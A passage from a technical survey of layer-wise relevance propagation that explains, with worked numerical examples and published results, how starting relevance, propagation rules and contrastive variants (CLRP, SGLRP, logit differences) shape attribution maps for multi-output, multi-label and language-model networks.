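With LRP-0 and a start of (6, 2), the map is (0, 6) + (4, −2) = (4, 4). This correctly explains the sum A + B, which equals 4·x1 + 2·x2 while both hidden units are active. But it explains the two heads poorly, because x1 and x2 appear equally important and both supportive, although x1 adds nothing to A and x2 lowers B. The only unit that distinguishes the two heads, h2, receives relevance of 2 from A and −2 from B. These cancel, so h2 contributes nothing to the map.

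The separate maps also cannot be recovered from their sum, because many pairs of maps add up to (4, 4). *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) argues similarly that, in explanations of classifiers, combining classes blurs the signals specific to each one, while explaining only the predicted class discards the evidence for the competing classes.

Bassi and colleagues encountered the problem while trying to reduce computing time. Their earlier network, ISNet, learns to ignore the backgrounds of images. During training, LRP produces maps and the loss function penalises relevance outside the object. ISNet needs a map for every class, because a mark in the background can change the decision by lowering another class's logit, and the predicted class's map would not show this. Training time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes. For a dataset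 with 120 dog breeds, they estimated that training would take about two months.

LRP-ε can be started from all the logits together as a shortcut, but positive background relevance from one logit can then cancel negative background relevance from another, which Bassi and colleagues call destructive interference. A network trained on the joint map alone could lower its penalty by balancing positive and negative background relevance instead of ignoring the background.

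Dual ISNet solves this by adding a second joint map made with the z⁺-rule, which produces no negative relevance, so nothing cancels. Each logit starts with the sum of its positive contributions. In the small network, these sums are 6 for A and 4 for B, and the map is (4, 6). The z⁺ map omits negative evidence, so the network also needs the LRP-ε map. Once the penalty on the z⁺ map has removed positive relevance from the background, none is left to cancel the negative relevance in the LRP-ε map.

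Bassi and colleagues also tried two ways of training with one map per image. Stochastic ISNet explains the highest logit half the time and another logit, chosen at random, the rest of the time. Selective ISNet explains a quantity derived from the softmax probability of the lowest-scoring class, which depends on every logit.

| Network | Maps per training image | Dog breeds, AUC | COVID-19, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
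| Ordinary classifier | 0 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| Original ISNet | One per class | Too slow to train | 0.773 |
| Dual ISNet | 2 | 0.905 | 0.715 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 1 | 0.857 | 0.731 |
| Selective ISNet | 1 | 0.798 | 0.770 |

In the dog experiment, each training photograph had a number in the background that indicated the breed. The scores in the table are for test photographs without the number. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks the right class above wrong ones (0.5 is chance). The COVID-19 scores are for chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

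All the ISNet variants clearly beat the ordinary classifier, but the order among the three faster ones reverses between the two tasks. When Bassi and colleagues also penalised relevance in intermediate layers, the three scored between 0.885 and 0.900 on the dog photographs. Joint maps can therefore be used for training, at least with the z⁺ map as a safeguard. The main comparison does not include a network trained on the joint LRP-ε map alone, so it is less clear how much damage the interference would do without the z⁺ map.

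### Merging heads into one neuron

Another way to explain several outputs together is to replace them with a single neuron whose weights are the sums of theirs. In the small network, the merged neuron has a weight of 1 + 1 = 2 on h1 and 2 − 2 = 0 on h2, and its value is 8. Under LRP-0, this is equivalent to starting both heads at once. The merged neuron sends all 8 units of relevance to h1, which divides them into (4, 4).

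The z⁺-rule gives a different result:

| Operation | Relevance of h1 | Relevance of h2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A alone | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Head B alone | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both heads started together | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Merged neuron | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When the heads are separate, the z⁺-rule keeps A's positive weight on h2 and ignores B's negative one. Merging the heads adds the two weights, which cancel before the rule applies. Linearity holds in both cases, but merging changes the network, so the merged neuron has its own column, which is not a combination of the columns for A and B.

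Without biases, an output that starts at its own value gives each lower neuron exactly that neuron's contribution, a_j·w_jk. Adding these contributions over several outputs is the same as adding the weights first, so merging the outputs makes no difference when the output layer uses LRP-0, whatever rules the lower layers use. The same is nearly true of LRP-ε with a small ε. Merging therefore hardly matters for the usual composites, but it matters a great deal when the z⁺-rule or the αβ-rule is used in every layer, including the output layer.

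### Heads with different units

In a multi-task network, the sum of the heads' maps depends on the units of each output. Suppose that A is a risk score and B is a distance of 2 metres. If B is measured in millimetres instead, it becomes 2,000 and its map becomes (4000, −2000). Adding the map for A gives (4000, −1994). The network still computes the same thing, but A now contributes almost nothing to the total, and the relevance of x2 has changed from positive to strongly negative.

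Some form of normalisation seems necessary, and there are several candidates, each amounting to a different choice of s. All rows in this table use LRP-0.

| Starting relevance | A | B | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output values, B in metres | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Output values, B in millimetres | 6 | 2,000 | 4,000 | −1,994 |
| 1 for every head | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Absolute values of each head's map add up to 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
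| Output values divided by typical variation (3 for A, 0.5 for B) | 2 | 4 | 8 | −2 |

x2 comes out as positive, negative or zero depending on the row, so the normalisation affects the answer at least as much as the network does.

Starting every head at 1 removes the units, but it can produce very large relevances when an output is close to zero. If head B's weight on h2 were −3.9 instead of −2, its output would be 0.1, and starting it at 1 would give relevances of (59, −58). Dividing each map by its total absolute relevance avoids this problem, but it gives a head that barely responded to the input as much weight as one that responded strongly.

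Dividing by typical variation, for example the output's standard deviation over the training data, is probably the most defensible option. It removes the units and keeps the differences in strength between inputs. It still assumes that a typical change in one output is as important as a typical change in another, which may well be false if one head estimates a pedestrian's distance and the other the weather. (An arbitrary zero point, as in a temperature scale, is a separate problem that rescaling does not solve.)

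Keeping one map per head is safer. If someone needs a single map, they usually want to explain a decision, such as whether to brake, and have a formula that combines the outputs into that decision. The weights in that formula then serve as the starting values.

Separate maps can also mislead when shown side by side. The plots in Koenen and Wright's package have a separate colour scale for each output because the scales usually differ greatly, so the same shade of red can stand for very different amounts of relevance in neighbouring panels. A small box in each plot gives the prediction and the sum of the relevances, which can help a careful reader notice the difference.

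### Four starting points for multi-label networks

The most direct study of starting values for multi-label networks is by Bello, Nápoles and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation of Multi-Label Neural Networks with Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They argue that LRP as it stands does not suit such networks because it starts from one neuron, and they propose four adaptations:

- Start every label at its own activation.
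- Start only the labels that the network predicts, meaning those whose activation exceeds a threshold.
- Start a single label, and repeat this for each label of interest.
- Merge the predicted labels into one neuron by combining their weights and activations, and start from that.

Starting relevance at a single label is ordinary LRP. LRP is linear in the starting relevance, so the maps for all labels and for the predicted labels are sums of single-label maps and add no information to them. The merged neuron is the only new operation, and it can produce a different map because Bello and colleagues use the αβ-rule in the output layer.

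They tested the four versions on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Examples | Attributes | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cal500 | Songs | 502 | 68 | 174 |
| emotions | Music and the moods it evokes | 593 | 72 | 6 |
| mediamill | News video | 43,807 | 120 | 101 |
| scene | Landscape photographs | 2,407 | 294 | 6 |
| yeast | Genes | 2,417 | 103 | 14 |

Each network was small, with two hidden layers. One layer had twice as many neurons as there were attributes, and the other had twice as many as there were labels.

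Bello and colleagues first tested whether the attributes with high relevance affected the predictions. They replaced the one, three or five most relevant attributes with random values and recorded the Hamming loss, the fraction of label assignments that the network gets wrong. The loss generally rose as they replaced more attributes. Replacing a single attribute had the largest effect on cal500 with the merged neuron. On mediamill the loss hardly changed at first, which they attribute to the dataset having more than five influential attributes.

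This is weak evidence for the maps. Replacing any attribute with a random value may cause errors, and the plots include no control in which randomly chosen attributes are replaced. Hamming loss also pools errors across all labels, so it doesn't show whether they occur on the labels the map was supposed to explain. The single-label version was tested only on one piece of music and one label from the emotions dataset, and the network stopped predicting that label after the replacement.

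The second test measured continuity, or whether similar inputs get similar explanations. For a pair of inputs, Bello and colleagues ranked the attributes by relevance for each input, then divided the distance between the two rankings by the distance between the inputs. The score is the largest such ratio, so lower is better.

| Start | cal500 | emotions | mediamill | scene | yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
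| All labels | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Predicted labels | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| One label | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Merged neuron | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Bello and colleagues conclude that the merged neuron is best for datasets with many labels or many attributes. The table clearly supports this only for mediamill. On cal500, which has the most labels, the merged neuron leads by 0.01. On scene, which they cite as the case with many attributes, it ties with the two summed versions, and on emotions it is the worst of the four. They leave the single-label row out of the comparison because it covers only the label l3, which they picked without a particular criterion. They also vary the threshold for predicted labels from −1 to 1 on the emotions data and find the best continuity near zero.

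Continuity is also a questionable way to choose among starting values. A method that ranked the attributes in the same order for every input would get a perfect score of 0 without explaining anything. If merging labels makes rankings more alike by cancelling what is specific to each label, the score would improve. Neither test includes a gradient or perturbation method for comparison.

### The coinfection case

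Bello and colleagues also applied the four versions to records of 42 patients with COVID-19 from a hospital in Santa Clara, Cuba. The network's three labels were no coinfection, bacterial coinfection and fungal coinfection. In a test that held out one patient at a time, the network got about 15 percent of label assignments wrong.

For one patient with both infections, the paper prints the relevance of every attribute, which makes it possible to check how the maps are related. These are some of the values:

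| Attribute | Bacterial label | Fungal label | Predicted labels together | Merged neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial resistance (A91) | 0.2422 | 0.4532 | 0.6954 | 0.6023 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (A84) | 0.1570 | 0.3329 | 0.4899 | 0.4325 |
| *Candida* (A83) | 0.1475 | 0.2067 | 0.3543 | 0.1998 |
| A medication (A52) | −0.0243 | 0.0362 | 0.0119 | 0.1371 |
| Age (A0) | −0.0463 | −0.0080 | −0.0543 | 0.0347 |
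| Uric acid (A79) | −0.1416 | −0.2594 | −0.4010 | −0.3336 |

The map for the predicted labels is the sum of the two single-label maps, up to rounding in the last digit. For antimicrobial resistance, 0.2422 + 0.4532 = 0.6954. Relevance can also cancel between labels. The medication A52 has slightly negative relevance for one infection and slightly positive relevance for the other, so its total is close to zero.

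The merged neuron's values differ from the sum. Its value for antimicrobial resistance is 0.6023, its value for A52 is more than ten times the sum, and its value for age has the opposite sign. A doctor would therefore get opposite answers from the two maps about whether the patient's age counted for or against the diagnosis, although both maps are supposed to explain the same pair of labels.

The map that starts from all three labels assigns antimicrobial resistance a relevance of 1.2347. By subtraction, 0.5393 of this comes from the label "no coinfection", which the network did not predict. With a threshold of zero, an unpredicted label has a zero or negative activation, and starting from a negative value reverses the signs under the αβ-rule. For example, if contributions of 1 and −4 add up to a score of −3, LRP-0 assigns 1 and −4, but the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 assigns −6 and 3. The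 map for all labels therefore probably mixes evidence for the two infections with evidence against their absence. This is harmless when the third label is the opposite of the other two, but with 174 labels, the same start would mix in evidence about every tag that does not apply to a song.

The totals are also a problem because the values in both maps, for all labels and for the predicted labels, add up to about zero. In the map for all labels, the positive and negative values each total about 6.48 in magnitude. Bello and colleagues present the αβ-rule as a way to conserve relevance exactly, but their formula mixes two sign conventions by subtracting the β term while requiring α + β = 1. Setting α = β = 0.5 would satisfy that condition and make every neuron pass on a total of zero, which fits the published values, though this setting is inferred. Whatever the cause, the values can rank the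 attributes but are not shares of the labels' scores.

The hospital's experts agreed with the attributes that the maps ranked highest for the two infections. But these attributes include drug resistance and the microbes found in the patient's cultures, which come close to being the diagnosis, so it would be surprising if an explanation ranked them low.

It is unclear whether the maps for the two labels are specific to those labels. The same three attributes rank highest in both maps, and the correlation between the maps across all attributes is about 0.9. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* gets twice as much relevance for the fungal label as for the bacterial one, and the fungus *Candida* ranks fourth for the bacterial label. The network may have learned this pattern from 42 patients, some of whom had both infections, or the propagation rule may be making the maps similar. Bello and colleagues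 did not test whether maps of different labels differ as they should.

Later work on multi-label explanation has mostly taken other approaches. White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, notes that the subject has received much less attention than single-label explanation. White's method, FLEX, fits a linear model to a classifier's predictions instead of using LRP, and gives each label a signed list of features. The linear model's weights form a matrix with one column per label, like M(x), but this matrix describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset instead of one input.

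FLEX pools data from all the labels to estimate how the features vary together, but still produces a separate explanation for each label. On a collection of emails with 53 labels, pooling raised FLEX's agreement with the classifier, measured by AUC, from 0.81 to 0.99, because most labels had too few examples to support an estimate of their own. White measured this agreement on the same data that FLEX was fitted to, which inflates both figures.

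### Several networks joined into one

LRP also works for the reverse arrangement, in which several networks feed one output layer. *Quantifying Explanations of Neural Networks in E-Commerce Based on LRP*, by Nguyen, Krause and colleagues, applies it to product recommendations in two online shops. One subnetwork processes a customer's general interactions with the shop, another processes personal information, and a recurrent network processes the most recent interactions in order. The three join in their hidden layers, and the combined network scores every product.

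The backward pass starts from the product with the highest score. Joining the networks requires no new rule because the neurons at the join are ordinary inputs to the next layer. Each neuron passes its relevance back into the subnetwork it came from.

Nguyen and colleagues total the relevance of the biases separately, so the score equals the input relevance plus the bias relevance. The ratio of input relevance to the score indicates how much a recommendation depends on the individual customer. In the jewellery shop, this ratio was 1.00 for customers with a clear top recommendation and 1.27 for customers whose top scores were almost tied. A ratio above 1 means that the biases counted against the product. Customers in the second group had interacted only with product categories, not with any product the network could recommend.

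They also compared propagation rules by checking how often the input with the highest relevance was the one whose removal changed the score most:

| Rule | Agreement with removal |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 98.0% |
| LRP-ε | 95.6% |
| LRP-γ | 90.8% |
| αβ-rule | 77.2% |
| Non-negative rule | 50.4% |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one expected from image networks, where LRP-0 gives the noisiest maps. The test itself may partly explain this, because Nguyen and colleagues removed an input by setting it to zero, and LRP-0 also makes a comparison with zero. These networks also have far fewer layers than a typical image classifier, so less noise can build up with LRP-0.

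### How software selects an output

Software for LRP differs in how users specify the starting relevance, and some of the defaults are risky for networks with several outputs.

In Koenen and Wright's R package, the user lists the outputs to be explained by number or by name. The package returns a separate map for each output, so ten inputs with four features each and three outputs to explain give a 10 × 4 × 3 array. For networks with several output layers, it returns a list of arrays. The package never adds the maps together, but its plotting function shows only the first computed output unless the user requests more. Its αβ-rule uses α = 0.5 and β = 1 − α by default, which conserves relevance if the β term is added, not subtracted.

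Zennit is more flexible. In Zennit's *Using Attributors*, the user supplies the whole starting vector, for example a one-hot vector (1 for the chosen output and 0 for the rest). *Writing Custom Attributors* explains that the user can instead supply a function of the network's outputs. The user can therefore set any start discussed above, including those that make little sense, in a line or two of code.

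Libraries interpret a one-hot starting vector differently. In Zennit, it is the starting relevance, so the LRP-0 map for head A would be (0, 1). *How does the Input×Gradient Framework work*, from LXT, a library for LRP on transformers, also starts from a one-hot vector, but treats it as a gradient and multiplies by the input at the end. This gives (0, 6), the same result as using the output's value as the starting relevance. For a single output, the two maps differ only in scale. But with 1 on both heads, the first calculation gives (2, 0) and the second gives (4, 4).

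SignXAI's *PyTorch Implementation*, which builds on Zennit, explains the largest output if the user does not specify one. This is a sensible default for a classifier with a single softmax, where the largest output is the predicted class. In a multi-label network, it leaves out every predicted label but one. If a multi-task network returns the outputs of all its heads in one vector, the default may compare, for example, a distance with a risk score and explain whichever number is larger. Changing the distance from metres to millimetres could then switch the explanation from one task to the other.

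## Why maps for different outputs look alike, and how contrast separates them

Under some propagation rules, the map hardly changes with the choice of output. Gu and colleagues showed this in 2018 on three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule, which follows only positive contributions, in every layer above. For each image, they mapped the three highest-scoring classes separately and made a fourth map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred.

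The four maps were almost identical. In a photograph with a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each marked both animals. Gu and colleagues conclude that such maps highlight whatever stands out in the foreground, regardless of class.

Maps for hidden neurons had the same problem. Gu and colleagues used an image of a toy shop to compute maps for eight active neurons in VGG16's first fully connected layer. The maps looked nearly the same, although the neurons had different weights and presumably different roles.

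### Masks and switches

Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity between maps for different classes to the ReLU mask and the pooling switches. The ReLU mask records which neurons are active. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance. The pooling switches record which neuron supplied the largest of several neighbouring activations to each max-pooling unit, and only that neuron receives the unit's relevance. The forward pass fixes both the mask and the switches before anyone chooses a class, so relevance from any class reaches the same neurons and, in the end, the same pixels.

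This explains why the same pixels have non-zero relevance in every map, but not why the amounts are so similar. In the small network, both hidden units are active, so heads A and B share one mask. LRP-0 still gives very different maps, (0, 6) for A and (4, −2) for B, while the z⁺-rule gives more similar ones, (2, 4) and (1, 1). Since all four maps share the same mask, the greater similarity under the z⁺-rule has to come from the rule itself.

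### Repeated averaging

*When Explanations Lie* (2019), by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, explains this better. Under the z⁺-rule, each layer has a matrix with one column per upper neuron, which lists the fraction of that neuron's relevance that goes to each lower neuron. The fractions are never negative, and each column adds up to 1. Multiplying all the layer matrices together gives the matrix M(x) from the previous section, which has one column per output.

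According to the theorem, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, apart from some special cases. Every column of that matrix is a multiple of the same column, so the maps for all outputs have the same shape. Under the z⁺-rule, they also have the same size if the outputs start with equal relevance, because every column adds up to 1.

The proof idea is geometric, and the small network illustrates it. Hidden unit h1 sends half of its relevance to each input, and h2 sends all of its relevance to x2. Every head's map is therefore a mixture of (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), whatever the head's weights, so x1 can never receive more than half of the relevance. Head B equals 4·x1 − x2 while both hidden units are active, so x1 is the only input whose increase raises it, but the z⁺-rule still gives x1 and x2 equal shares.

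Every additional layer narrows the range again:

```
                                A       B       gap
Share of relevance at h1        2/3     1       1/3
Share of relevance at x1        1/3     1/2     1/6
```

The trunk layer halves the gap between the heads. Ten more layers with the same fractions would divide it by another 1,024. A layer preserves the gap completely only if its neurons draw on entirely separate inputs, which is the sort of special case that the theorem has to exclude. (Convolutional networks come close to this for distant parts of an image, because neurons far apart depend on different pixels. Maps therefore probably converge faster within a region than between regions.)

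Sixt and colleagues also tested trained networks with a random-logit test, which compares the map for the correct class with the map for a logit chosen at random. The two should differ if a method's map depends on which output it explains. They examined eight methods that replace the gradient with modified backward rules: deep Taylor decomposition, LRP, Excitation Backpropagation, PatternAttribution, DeepLIFT, Deconvolution, RectGrad and Guided Backpropagation. All except DeepLIFT gave maps that did not depend on the parameters of the later layers, which tell the classes apart.

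*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that theories of this kind describe known behaviour but predict nothing new. It proposes instead that the maps represent the input information the network used in its decision, rather than scores for the inputs. On that reading, similar maps for different classes need not be a mistake, since the classes may rely on the same information. But a map of that information still does not show why the network chose one class over another. The general problem also persists, and Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks as the typical result of undisclosed changes to the backward rules, with Guided Backpropagation as their example.

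### Which rules escape

The theorem requires non-negative matrices, so it does not apply to LRP-0, which keeps the sign of every contribution. Head B's column under LRP-0 is (2, −1), far outside the range that the z⁺-rule allows. DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a baseline input, also keeps the signs.

Composites lie in between. The table below compares the two heads' maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that are identical up to scale and 0 for maps at right angles.

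| Rule | Map for A | Map for B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule everywhere | (2, 4) | (1, 1) | 0.95 |
| LRP-0 in the heads, z⁺-rule in the trunk | (2, 4) | (2, 0) | 0.45 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | (0, 6) | (4, −2) | −0.45 |

A signed rule in the output layer alone is enough to separate the heads here, because it lets B send negative relevance to h2, which removes x2 from B's map. The composites that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended in 2019 work the same way. They are the best answer LRP's developers have to the problem, although they came shortly before the theorem and were not a response to it. They don't remove the averaging, so the lower layers of a deep network still blur whatever differences the top layers pass down.

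### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues propose keeping the z⁺-rule but changing the relevance at the output, where propagation starts. They noticed that the pixels specific to a class receive somewhat more relevance in that class's map than in the maps for other classes. Subtracting one map from another should therefore remove what they share and leave the specific pixels.

Contrastive LRP (CLRP) starts the backward pass with the target class's score at its own output and an equal negative amount spread evenly over all the other classes. With 1,000 classes and a score of 20, each of the others starts at −20/999, or about −0.02. Gu and colleagues describe the method as the difference of two maps, but a single pass with both positive and negative starting values gives the same result because the backward pass is linear in the starting relevance. CLRP then sets any negative pixel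 relevance to zero.

```
CLRP for A     start 6 on A, −6 on B
               6·(1/3, 2/3) − 6·(1/2, 1/2) = (−1, 1)
               after clipping (0, 1)

CLRP for B     start −2 on A, 2 on B
               2·(1/2, 1/2) − 2·(1/3, 2/3) = (1/3, −1/3)
               after clipping (1/3, 0)
```

After contrast, only x2 remains in the map for head A, and only x1 remains in the map for head B. This is right, since A = 3·x2 and B = 4·x1 − x2. The ordinary z⁺ maps gave both inputs positive relevance for both heads.

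With contrast, the map no longer conserves the output score. Equal amounts of positive and negative relevance enter the network, so before clipping the map sums to zero instead of dividing the score of 6 among the inputs. After clipping, the totals are 1 and 1/3, which don't correspond to any quantity in the network.

Convergence to rank one can still be a problem for CLRP. If the columns of M(x) were exactly equal, the subtraction would leave a map of zeros. CLRP works because the convergence is incomplete, and its map consists entirely of the differences that the averaging has not yet removed. In the small network with ten more averaging layers, the map for A would be about (−0.001, 0.001), which would look the same as (−1, 1) after the usual rescaling for display.

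Gu and colleagues also tried a second version, which they call CLRP2, that contrasts the target with its own opposite. It negates the target's last-layer weights, makes a map for this artificial neuron with the same starting relevance, and subtracts that map from the original. For head B, the negated weights are −1 on h1 and 2 on h2, so the z⁺-rule sends all the relevance through h2 to x2. The result is (1, 1) − (0, 2) = (1, −1), or (1, 0) after clipping. For head A, CLRP2 is undefined because both negated weights are negative, so the z⁺-rule has no positive contributions to divide the relevance among. A real output neuron has thousands of weights of both signs, so this is unlikely in practice.

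CLRP2 changes the weights as well as the starting values, but it needs no other outputs. It can therefore be used for hidden neurons, where the other neurons in the layer are not a natural opposite. Applied to the eight toy-shop neurons, it gave maps centred on a lion, a gorilla, a monkey, an elephant's eye, a bird, a panda and, for two of the neurons, the same tiger. Gu and colleagues then blanked out the patch that each map ranked highest, and the neuron that the map explained often lost more activation than the others. They also found that many active neurons share the same map even with CLRP2.

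### Weighting rivals by probability

CLRP penalises a class that is clearly in the picture and a class that is obviously absent by the same amount. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to this and take the weights from the softmax instead. Their method, SGLRP, starts each output at the derivative of the target's probability with respect to that output's logit. If the target has probability p and a rival has probability q, the starting values are:

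```
target          p·(1 − p)
each rival      −p·q
```

The negative values again add up to the same amount as the positive one. The difference from CLRP appears only when there are at least three classes. Suppose that the logits are 6, 5 and 0 and that the first class is the target:

| | Target | Close rival | Distant rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.002 |
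| CLRP start | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| SGLRP start | 0.197 | −0.196 | −0.001 |

SGLRP puts more than 99 percent of the penalty on the close rival. With two outputs, the single rival receives the whole penalty under both SGLRP and CLRP, so their maps differ only in scale. For head A of the small network, SGLRP starts with 0.0177 and −0.0177 and gives (−0.0029, 0.0029), which is CLRP's (−1, 1) scaled down.

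In Iwana and colleagues' examples, SGLRP is good at removing a specific competing object. For "spider web", it removed almost all of the spider from the map. They also report that CLRP has more difficulty when many classes resemble the target, as with the water ouzel, since ImageNet includes about 60 other kinds of bird. Both methods do badly when the target fills the whole image or is only a minor part of it. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the relevance of the other objects overwhelmed that of the sauce.

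SGLRP can also fail numerically. When the target's logit exceeds its rivals' by about 18, its probability p rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. The target then starts at zero and its rivals start slightly below zero, so the map is blank after clipping. Dividing all the starting values by p·(1 − p) algebraically, before computing them, avoids this. The target then starts at 1, and each rival starts at minus its share of the remaining probability, which can be computed from the rivals' logits alone.

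SGLRP's starting values measure how fast the output probability would change, so SGLRP doesn't divide up the probability either. Its map for A adds up to zero, although the probability of A is 0.982. Iwana and colleagues nevertheless describe SGLRP as propagating the relevance of the output probability.

### Contrasts that add up to a difference

Some contrasts conserve a meaningful quantity. If the starting relevance is A's value at output A and minus B's value at output B, the total is A − B = 4. Any rule that conserves relevance divides this difference among the inputs, though whether the division makes sense depends on the rule.

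| Start on A and B | Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and −6 (CLRP) | z⁺-rule everywhere | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 and −2 | z⁺-rule everywhere | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 and −2 | LRP-0 in the heads, z⁺-rule in the trunk | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 and −2 | LRP-0 everywhere | −4 | 8 | 4 |

While both hidden units are active, A − B equals 4·x2 − 4·x1, so the last row matches the network exactly. The second row misleadingly gives x1 positive relevance, although raising x1 narrows A's lead over B. Head B starts with only a third as much relevance as A, so subtracting its map removes too little of what the two maps share. With the z⁺-rule in every layer, the subtraction can either cancel the shared part completely or leave a meaningful total, but not both.

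The composite in the third row avoids this dilemma. Under LRP-0, the two heads send 4 and −4 to h1, which cancel. All the remaining relevance goes through h2, the only unit that distinguishes the heads. The result is the same if one first merges the two heads into a single neuron whose weights are A's minus B's, which are 0 on h1 and 4 on h2. One can apply any rule to this neuron, because the subtraction removes the shared evidence before the rule divides the relevance.

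A logit difference is also unaffected by the manipulation that Lerma and Lucas used against heatmaps of logits, because they added the same amount to every logit, and this amount cancels in the subtraction.

With many classes, the user has to choose one rival class or average over several. One way to average is to start the target at its logit and each rival at minus its logit times a weight. The weight is the rival's share of the probability not assigned to the target. The relevance then sums to the target's logit minus the weighted average of the rivals' logits.

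### Labels and tasks without a softmax

SGLRP gets its contrast from the softmax, where raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. With sigmoid outputs, each label's probability depends only on its own score, so the derivative of the target's probability with respect to every other label's score is zero. Relevance therefore starts only at the target, and SGLRP produces an ordinary LRP map on a smaller scale. To get a contrastive map for sigmoid outputs, the user has to choose the contrast by hand.

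CLRP's even spread across the other labels is a poor choice for a multi-label network. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, it would count the evidence for "beach" against "dog", although both labels are correct. It makes more sense to contrast "dog" with a label that people might confuse with it, such as "wolf". CLRP2's negated weights may suit sigmoid labels best, since they contrast "dog" only with "not dog". But neither Gu and colleagues nor Iwana and colleagues tested a multi-label network. Gu and colleagues did apply CLRP to many photographs with several objects, and report that the maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense. They suggest that one reason is that VGG16 was not trained for multi-label classification.

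In a multi-task network, the difference between a risk score and a distance is meaningless, so the propagation cannot start from 6 and −2. CLRP avoids the problem of units because its penalty on B depends only on the value of A. Switching B from metres to millimetres would therefore leave the map unchanged. However, the map shows only which inputs account for a larger share of one head's output than of the other's.

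### Pointing and masking tests

Both papers measured whether contrast improves the maps, using VGG16 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. (Gu and colleagues also used AlexNet. They first had to move LRP to a graphics processor, which cut the time per VGG16 map from 30 seconds to 0.18.)

The pointing game checks whether a map's highest point lies inside a hand-drawn box around the target object. This is too easy on ImageNet, where always pointing at the centre of the picture scores surprisingly well. Gu and colleagues therefore kept only the strongest pixels, enough to make up a chosen share of the map's total, and checked whether they lay inside the box. Both versions of CLRP were consistently more accurate than LRP on both networks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals at every ReLU, was more accurate than CLRP on VGG16 when only the strongest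 pixels remained.

Their masking test replaced a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the map's highest point with the average colour values at that position in the dataset. They then recorded how much the activation for the correct class fell:

| Map | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
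| CLRP | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On AlexNet, CLRP improves on LRP by more than a quarter. On VGG16, the gain is only about 4 percent for CLRP and 5 percent for CLRP2, and Guided Backpropagation beats both by a wide margin. Gu and colleagues classify Guided Backpropagation as a method whose maps do not depend on the class, so its better result suggests that the test mostly measures how well a method finds the most prominent object. Many ImageNet pictures have one main object, and the correct class usually names it.

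Iwana and colleagues recognized this problem and tested for it in two steps. They first masked patches of 1 to 9 pixels across for the correct class. Masking based on SGLRP lowered that class's probability more than masking based on LRP or CLRP at every patch size, but Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with the coarser maps of Grad-CAM, did slightly better for patches of 5 pixels or more. They then ran a harder version of the test on the class with the second-highest probability, which is often a less prominent object in the same picture.

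This time SGLRP had the best results at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than CLRP. Masking the highest point of the ordinary LRP map even raised the probability of the class the map was supposed to explain, as masking a random point did. This is probably because the highest point lay on the main object, so masking it weakened the leading class. Of the tests in the two papers, this one supports contrast most convincingly, because a map that only marks the main object fails it.

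In their own pointing game, Iwana and colleagues varied the fraction of positive pixels they kept. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when they kept less than 67 percent, and SGLRP was more accurate above that. SGLRP therefore leaves fewer positive pixels outside the object's bounding box, while Guided Grad-CAM's strongest pixels fall inside it more often. SGLRP was more accurate than the other LRP methods at every fraction.

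These comparisons show that contrast improves on the z⁺-rule, but none of them includes a composite, so they don't show whether contrast is better than using a signed rule near the output. Contrast and composites can also be combined, and the language-model work described next uses a signed rule with a contrast.

### Logit differences in language models

A language model's errors suggest an obvious contrast: why did the model write this token and not the right one? Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, put this question to models that had failed on standard benchmarks. They attribute the difference between two logits,

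difference = h · (w_wrong − w_right),

where h is the last hidden state and each w is the column of output weights for one token. This is the merged neuron from above, with a vocabulary in place of two heads. AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers, then carries the difference back to the prompt. Tokens with positive relevance favour the wrong choice, and tokens with negative relevance favour the right one.

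The method needs a single wrong token and a single right one, and finding them takes most of the effort. Four large language models each propose the first token at which an answer goes wrong, and human annotators check the cases where at least two models agree. Tan and colleagues then search the failing model's ten most likely tokens for a replacement that would put the answer back on a correct path. If there is none, they search a larger model's ten most likely tokens, and if that also fails, they choose a token themselves. They also require a logit difference above 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

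Most failures do not survive this procedure.

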